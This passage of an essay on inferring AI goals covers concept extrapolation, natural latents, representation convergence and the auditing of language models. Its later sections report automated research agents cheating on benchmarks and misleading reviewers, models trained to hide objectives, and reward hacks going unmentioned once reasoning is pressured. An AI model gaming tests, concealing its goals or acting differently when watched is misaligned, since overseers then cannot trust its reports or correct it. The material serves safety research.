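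### Finding out which features separate

Armstrong and colleagues tested part of the plan on simpler problems. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering" and extending them to the new situation "concept extrapolation". Both terms cover a continuum from recognising a repainted car to adopting a new theory of physics. If one method works along the whole continuum, robot experiments could provide evidence about ontological shifts. Armstrong says only practical work will settle whether it does.

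The first problem was to classify pictures. In one training set, every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face had the word "sad", so the labels fitted both the expression and the text. The program then received unlabelled pictures in which the expression and the text did not match, and it had to produce one classifier based on expression and another based on text. A person could choose between the classifiers with a single answer.

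The unlabelled pictures are essential because even a simple image has many features. For example, each labelled picture might show one handwritten digit above another, with both always 0 or both always 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top digit also distinguishes the classes. The useful division is between top and bottom if the new pictures show a 0 above a 1, but between left and right if they show digits whose left and right halves don't match. Unlabelled data can therefore show which features can vary separately, but not which ones people care about.

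*CoinRun* (2023) applied the method to the game in which agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The new agent trained in levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no reward information. Its algorithm compared the new levels with the old ones and generated two candidate rewards, and one extra bit of information identified the correct one. The agent then went back for the coin where a standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level. A more cautious version did not use the extra bit and maximised the average of the two rewards.

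This agent's body and controls did not change, and the coin remained the same kind of object, so the experiment does not test an ontological shift. It does suggest an easy addition to tests with a held-out body. Before training the new robot, researchers could show the reward-learning program unlabelled footage of it moving at random. If the robot sometimes reached the zone without any blocks, the footage would distinguish "agent near zone" from "blocks in zone", and asking a person one question could settle which was the goal.

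The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a difficulty for any such method. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows longer almost every day, so the world is always in a new state. Any goal could in principle reverse the next time the blockchain grows. Averaging the candidate goals wouldn't help, because a goal and its opposite cancel out. Armstrong's reply is to ignore reversals unless something in the evidence points to one. Held-out bodies raise the same difficulty. "Deliver the blocks, unless you are a gripper" fits every video of the three sticks, and researchers reject it only because they see no reason for the exception.

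### Does carbon-13 count?

Armstrong has also argued that toy models of ontological shift are misleading. Suppose a diamond-making agent has only encountered carbon-12, the common form of carbon. In its training, carbon-12 in a diamond structure counted as good, while other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements counted as bad. The agent then finds some carbon-13, which has an extra neutron in each atom. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 or like the other elements, and both policies fit the training perfectly. The common-sense rule that any atom with six protons is carbon would include carbon-13, but nothing in the training selects that rule.

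Armstrong concludes that this problem has no solution, and that any method that produces an answer relies on an unstated assumption. A more detailed example would be easier. If the diamond is for a wedding ring, carbon-13 will probably do, though it may not if the agent also values purity. The designers may also have views on how the agent should extend its goals. A toy model leaves out this information, so it makes a question about people's values look like a search for a formula.

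The corridor example supports this argument. The formula chose the right end over "three steps from the left end" because the sensors could identify the right end, and the only check on the answer was that it agreed with intuition.

The argument combines two claims, and only the first holds for the existing block-pushing tests. The first is that the training data fit several extensions of the goal, and the theorems about identifying rewards are a more exact form of this claim. The second is that no correct extension exists until people decide on one. This is false for these tests because everyone agrees that a block delivered by the gripper counts as much as one delivered by a stick, and the benchmark counts them the same way. A program that learned otherwise would be wrong, even if its training data couldn't have revealed the error.

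However, a new body can make an agreed goal unclear. The sticks and the gripper push blocks across a flat surface, so "in the zone" never had to specify a height. Suppose the next robot can lift. If it holds a block ten centimetres above the zone, most people would say that it hasn't finished. If it stacks all three blocks in the zone, they might disagree about whether it has. As with the wedding ring, the answer would depend on the larger purpose, which no video of a stick shows. A stack is fine if a lorry will collect the blocks, but useless if each block has to support one leg of a table.

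Robotics researchers usually avoid such cases, as in MAGICAL, because a benchmark needs known correct answers. Robot tests can therefore measure whether a program finds an answer that people already have, but they provide much less evidence about what it should do when people have not yet formed one.

### The hope that concepts converge

Translation would be much easier if any good model of the world contained roughly the same concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which introduced a project to test it, divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world. A gear has a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. The second is that people's everyday concepts are summaries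 of this kind. The third is that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts are certain to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains these observations with hidden variables, or latents, which may be completely different. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

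P(X₁, X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ)

H(Λ|X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ|X₂) ≈ 0

The first condition, mediation, means that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. In the second, redundancy, H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one of the two parts. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about a distant one.

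If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latents determine it, as long as they also account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's latent can be worked out from either part alone, so it belongs to what the parts share, and Bob's latents contain all of that. Conversely, a concept that is certain to translate must be recoverable from each part, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as a latent.

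The result tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. We can usually predict from the first batch whether heads or tails will be in the majority in the second, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem doesn't require either agent to have a particular body, only that both can make predictions about the same two parts of the world. But an agent usually changes its model because the old one made mistakes. In the corridor, the four-square model predicts that it takes three steps to get from the left end to the right end, and the five-square model predicts that it takes four. The theorem applies only to things that both models predict equally well, and the goal may depend on other things.

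It also offers no way to choose between a goal and a proxy. Suppose two cameras photograph the arena at the end of a block-pushing run. Each picture shows how many blocks are in the zone and how near the robot is to it, so any model that fully accounts for what the pictures share must contain both quantities in some form. A reward-learning program that had mistakenly learned "agent near zone" as the goal could translate that mistake perfectly into the new model.

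### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell offer the theorem as an explanation for a convergence they think is already visible. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests they have most of the concept before they hear the word. For AI systems, Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

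In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact of network size. Some similarity scores rise when networks have more numbers in each layer, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which inflates the scores of networks with many layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, measured the similarity that arose by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level.

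They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among the items. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another score counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed about which items are close together, but not about the distances between them. The language models dated from 2022 and 2023, so the result may not hold for current ones.

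The distinction matters for learned rewards because XIRL scores an agent by the distance between its current image and the goal. If networks agree only about which inputs are neighbours, a goal stated as "closer to these examples than to those" might survive a change of network better than one stated as a distance. Nobody has shown this for reward learning, and Gröger and colleagues studied general-purpose models, not encoders like XIRL's.

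In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute how much the correction proves. They show that correcting the score of the best match over many layers can remove a real trend, because the score expected by chance also rises with some properties of the networks. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected CKA score still rose with the size of the language model. They conclude that whether the overall structure converges is still an open question.

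*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had offered evidence for such a convergence by comparing the shortest networks of links that connect all the items in each model. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence is again about neighbours.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. In language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was greatest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models had an average CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so training had made them less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data, and compares the models to mammals whose early visual systems are similar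 but whose systems for planning and movement differ greatly. If this is right, a robot and its demonstrator might represent the blocks in much the same way but differ in how they represent what to do with them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar internal patterns do not establish what they represent. Two networks may have similar patterns because both track a spurious correlation. The paper suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks, which is closer to what the robot experiments do.

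The theory is also incomplete. *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on the natural-abstraction research, explains that we can learn much from natural latents about what information a model has to pass around, but much less about how the model represents it. How trained networks come to represent the structure of the world is still wide open. A reader's comment adds that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that uses them, so an AI system might have no reason to form them. Armstrong notes in the AXRP interview that even temperature has split into two concepts, the physicist's quantity and how hot or cold people feel. The theorem covers the first, but someone who asks a robot to make the room comfortable means the second.

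Some concepts depend on the agent's body. Two robots with the same model of a kitchen would disagree about which cups are "within reach" if one had longer arms. A robot that learned from videos to leave a cup within reach of the person at the table could measure the distance with its own arm, the demonstrator's or the person's. If all three arms were the same length in the videos, the footage would not show which one to use.

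## What the robot tests leave out about advanced AI systems

Someone watching the kitchen robot could see where it left the cup and judge whether that was close enough. People who oversee language-model agents often have no such check. These agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and searching the web. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining), then train it further to behave as they want (post-training). Such an agent differs from the robot in the block task in at least five ways that matter for identifying goals. Four make the problem harder, and the fifth may make it easier.

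### When nobody can count the blocks

The block-pushing benchmark has a correct score for every run. Researchers can score some language model failures in a similar way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of these, including deception, where a model states something it knows to be false, and sycophancy, where it departs from the truth because the user believes something else. AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce each failure in small open models.

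Each method received a score on three to five benchmarks for the failure in question. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap closed between the model's score before the extra training and a perfect score of 1. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would get 0, while one that closed half the gap on all three would get 0.5. Using several benchmarks has a similar purpose to using several bodies, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the results did not generalise.

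When the agents had several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. These methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposals for. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the results show that agents can make quick progress on alignment when they can use a benchmark to check whether a method worked, though no such benchmark exists for failures that nobody has thought of.

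Research proposals are harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge safety experiment proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair.

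The preferences matched 53% of the time before the discussions, barely more than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and even then it was 68%, based on 65 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models they tested in August 2026, agreed 60% of the time.

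A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which the schedule confirms. More time might raise agreement, since some of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the text. But other disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and agreement would not settle that question. It may well have a correct answer, unlike the question of whether carbon-13 counts as carbon, but the researchers had no way to look it up.

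*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AI agents that take over alignment research could produce convincing work with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next system was safe. When a stick in the robot tests leaves two blocks behind, it does not create this false confidence, because the failure is easy to see.

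Tests with known answers are useful because they check the method, just as testing a new thermometer in melting ice checks it against a known temperature. If a reward-learning method cannot recover the goal "blocks in the zone" from a thousand videos, there is little reason to trust it with a goal that nobody can check. Success is weaker evidence, because a method that recovers this goal may still fail on a very different one.

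### When the evaluator misses something

Everything that matters in the block task is visible, but someone who evaluates a language-model agent may have to judge a long program or a proof that they only partly understand. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what a learning program can still infer from such a person's feedback. In a 2017 experiment they discuss, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators, watching on video, sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. Taken at face value, their approval rewards keeping the hand between the camera and the ball. A program that knew what the evaluators believed could instead infer that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

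In Lang and Forré's theory, people judge a run by its features, such as "the hand holds the ball". The person's ontology, λ, lists how strongly each feature is really present in a run ξ. If R(ω) is the value that the person places on feature ω, the true worth of the run is

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω)

The sum is over all the features. The person may be unable to work out λ. They see an observation o, such as a video, and form a belief ε(o, ω) about how strongly each feature is present. Their feedback is therefore

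F(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω)

The values R are the same in both formulas, so a program given ε can work out R from the feedback, then use λ to calculate the true worth of any run.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with code that contains a security flaw. In a simplified version, an evaluator values working code at 3, simplicity at 1 and a security flaw at −5. The learning program does not know these numbers. It sees only the evaluator's scores for three pieces of code:

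| Code | What the evaluator believes | What is true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | works, simple | works, simple | 4 |
| B | works | works, has a flaw | 3 |
| C | works, has a flaw | works, has a flaw | −2 |

Suppose the program receives only the scores for A and B, and is told that the evaluator missed the flaw in B. It can infer that working code is worth 3 and simplicity 1, but the scores give it no information about flaws. A reward that adds 10 points for every flaw fits the scores exactly. No number of further examples like A and B could rule out that reward, just as more ploughs could not rule out "agent near zone".

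The evaluator noticed the flaw in C, so the program can use C's score to work out the flaw's value, which must be −2 − 3 = −5. It can then correct the evaluator's score for B from 3 to −2. If the program had wrongly assumed that the evaluator noticed both flaws, it would have had two conflicting scores for the same combination of features, and the best compromise would have been 0.5.

The general result describes the ambiguity that remains once the program has all the feedback:

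ambiguity = Λ(ker E ∩ V)

V is the set of feature values that the program treats as possible. The kernel of E, ker E, contains every change to the feature values that would leave all the evaluator's scores the same. Λ converts those changes into changes in the true worth of runs. The ambiguity disappears if every such change between values in V also leaves the true worth of every possible run the same. One way to guarantee this is to show the evaluator enough examples that the features of any possible run are a weighted sum of the features they believed they saw. The evaluator does not have to be right about every example.

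Background knowledge can replace some of the examples by making V smaller. Lang and Forré also describe a program that has to learn which children's stories a girl called Alice enjoys. Her enjoyment depends on four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitable stories are enough to work out how much she likes or dislikes each feature. If the program already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, it needs only three stories.

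The theory is demanding because the program has to know what the evaluator believes about each example, including any mistaken beliefs. It also covers only cases like the code example, where the evaluator knows what a security flaw is but fails to spot one. If an AI system uses a concept that the evaluator lacks, that concept is not among the features, so the theory gives it no value of its own. People would first have to decide whether they cared about it.

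Robot experiments could test the more tractable part. The grasping hand was a robot too, so the gap comes from how researchers have designed the cross-embodiment tests. They could collect preferences from people who watch the arena through a low camera, which makes a block just in front of the zone look as if it is inside. Some videos would also include an overhead view. A program that modelled the labellers' mistakes should teach the held-out body to push the blocks all the way in, while one that treated their preferences as correct might teach it to stop short.

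### Recovering goals from a language model

A reward learned for a robot is a function separate from the robot's policy. Researchers can plot it during a failed run, use it to compare two agents, or use it to train a different robot body. A language model leaves training as a single large network, with no part labelled as its goal. Its developers may still have the reward they used, but experiments in CoinRun showed that a policy trained on a correct reward can learn to pursue something else. The developers therefore have to infer the model's goals, if it has any, from its behaviour and internal workings.

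In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator can do this. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

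| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of varied raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model generated many different prompts for the investigator to use. Without that help, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity worked less well than the best prompting tools, although some of them helped with the easiest models to investigate.

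Success also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time with models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but it helped much less with models trained on example conversations. The second group is closer to the CoinRun agent, which never read a description of the goal it was learning. The 58% figure may therefore overstate how often this method would find a goal that had emerged by accident.

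Even a correct guess about a model's behaviour may not identify its goal. A model that flatters users might have learned to please them, or to get high ratings from whoever grades its answers. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until a user asks for harsh criticism and a grader rewards it. An investigator who finds the flattery still has to infer the goal behind it, which is the problem inverse reinforcement learning tries to solve.

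Asking the model is unreliable too. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary language model and to a version trained to have a hidden objective. The ordinary model falsely confessed on four questions, including to having a hidden objective.

Some researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models, though *IR³* (2026) notes that its use for auditing them has been limited. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that had already been trained to be less toxic, with scores from a toxicity classifier as the reward. Their program compared this model's answers with those the model gave before that training. It assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of numerical features from a pretrained encoder. The program estimated a probability distribution over possible sets of weights, which should narrow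 as it processes more answers.

Bou and colleagues then trained the original model on the average recovered reward. The model's toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This resembles training a new body on a learned reward, except that the learner was the same language model the expert had started from, so a reward tied to that model's peculiarities might have passed the test.

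Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by adding up the logarithms of the uncertainty in each weight. This sum can keep falling as the uncertainty in most weights shrinks, even if one weight stays as uncertain as before. The score could therefore improve steadily while the demonstrations still fail to separate the goal from a feature like the brightness of the lamp. For this reason, they also check how uncertain the reward is for particular answers, for example after adding irrelevant keywords to the prompt.

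The strongest counterargument is that researchers can look inside a language model, whereas a program that watches an expert has access only to the expert's behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with three planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional brand of dessert. The researchers compared each altered model's internal activity with what a reference set of models would predict, then looked for features in the difference. Suppressing those features reduced expression of the objectives from 100% to zero in both models tested. Suppression sometimes also made the answers generic, so the researchers present the method as a diagnostic tool.

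This shows more than any behavioural test could, because it links the behaviour to something researchers can switch off. However, they already had prompts that brought out each objective, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator had to discover what to look for, and access to the model's internals helped it much less.

Robot tests also share a problem with advanced AI systems. XIRL's encoder is a neural network that nobody can read, so researchers had to infer what it had learned from its scores. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a language model write the reward as computer code. The method repeatedly revises the code to fit an expert's demonstrations, in tasks that include simulated robots and the use of Android apps. A person can read the code and may notice that it rewards the position of the agent instead of the position of the blocks. Nobody can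 yet check in this way what a language model has itself learned to pursue.

### When the agent knows about the test

The short stick behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring its success, because nothing in its inputs distinguishes a test from practice. A language-model agent may be able to tell the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded.

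A monitoring program read the records of 1,601 attempts by Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. One agent planning to build a forbidden kind of training data wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough.

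An agent that can recognise tests could have a new kind of proxy goal, "do the task properly when someone is checking". This goal leads to the same behaviour as "do the task properly" in every test that the agent recognises, so more tests of that kind provide no evidence about which goal it has, just as more robots that could not reach the switch provided no evidence against the lamp reward. A held-out body would not help if the agent could tell that it was in an experiment.

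Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can catch some of this, but only if the agent writes it down. In a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

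Developers can partly address this by making tests harder to recognise and by avoiding training methods that teach a model to hide its reasoning. When Chen and colleagues had an agent improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. The second run in Google's report suggests that a model does not necessarily become less open as it trains. But none of this shows that an unrecognised test would have given the same result. OpenAI cautions in its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

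Researchers could reproduce part of the problem with a robot by putting a light in the arena and penalising a shortcut only while the light was on. The robot would probably learn to take the shortcut in the dark, and they could then test whether their methods for inferring its goal detected this from runs with the light on. But the robot would only need to learn what one light meant, whereas a language model might infer that a situation was artificial from many small details, including some that the designers had not noticed.

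### What pretraining already supplies

XIRL's encoder had learned nothing about blocks, zones or tidying up before it was trained on the videos. It had to learn a measure of progress from a few thousand recordings of one task. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on many descriptions of what people want, what they count as cheating and how instructions go wrong before post-training begins. If it already represents the intended goal, post-training may only have to select that goal from the model's existing concepts, which could require much less evidence than learning the concept from scratch.

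Chen and colleagues' work on Claude Opus 4.8 offers some support for this. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to produce training data that would reduce all ten failures together. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples, while earlier published methods for other language models used between 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons. The model trained on those examples scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

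In the experiments with small open models, 74% of the automated researchers' methods used answers written by the model being trained. Answers from stronger models were not allowed, so the improvements could not have come from copying those models. A model can be trained on its own honest answers only if it can already produce them.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.8 had already received some training relevant to alignment, so these figures do not measure the effect of pretraining alone. The agent also chose its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and neither version's score measures failures outside the ten.

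Pretraining might also help when evaluators miss things. Lang and Forré's method requires knowing what an evaluator believes, but nobody can write down all of a person's concepts. They suggest using a large pretrained model instead. Its concepts could differ from the evaluator's, as long as a linear formula could translate them into the evaluator's concepts. They find sparse autoencoders encouraging because these tools convert a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The translation would also have to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes. In the code example, the pretrained model would have to detect the flaw in B and also predict that the evaluator would overlook it. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and have not tested it.

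A serious objection to relying on pretraining is that it also supplies the proxies. A model trained on text about honesty has also been trained on text about flattery, grading and what people say when they want to seem honest. It can represent "give the answer that the user will like" as easily as "give the true answer". Its training text probably also describes tests of AI systems, which may make those tests easier for it to recognise. A small encoder that had never been trained on these ideas could not learn a goal that depended on them.

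Developers therefore still need tests in which pursuing a proxy leads to different behavior from pursuing the intended goal, such as RoboValue's altered instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol often failed that test, although it can surely explain the difference between hanging two mugs and hanging three.
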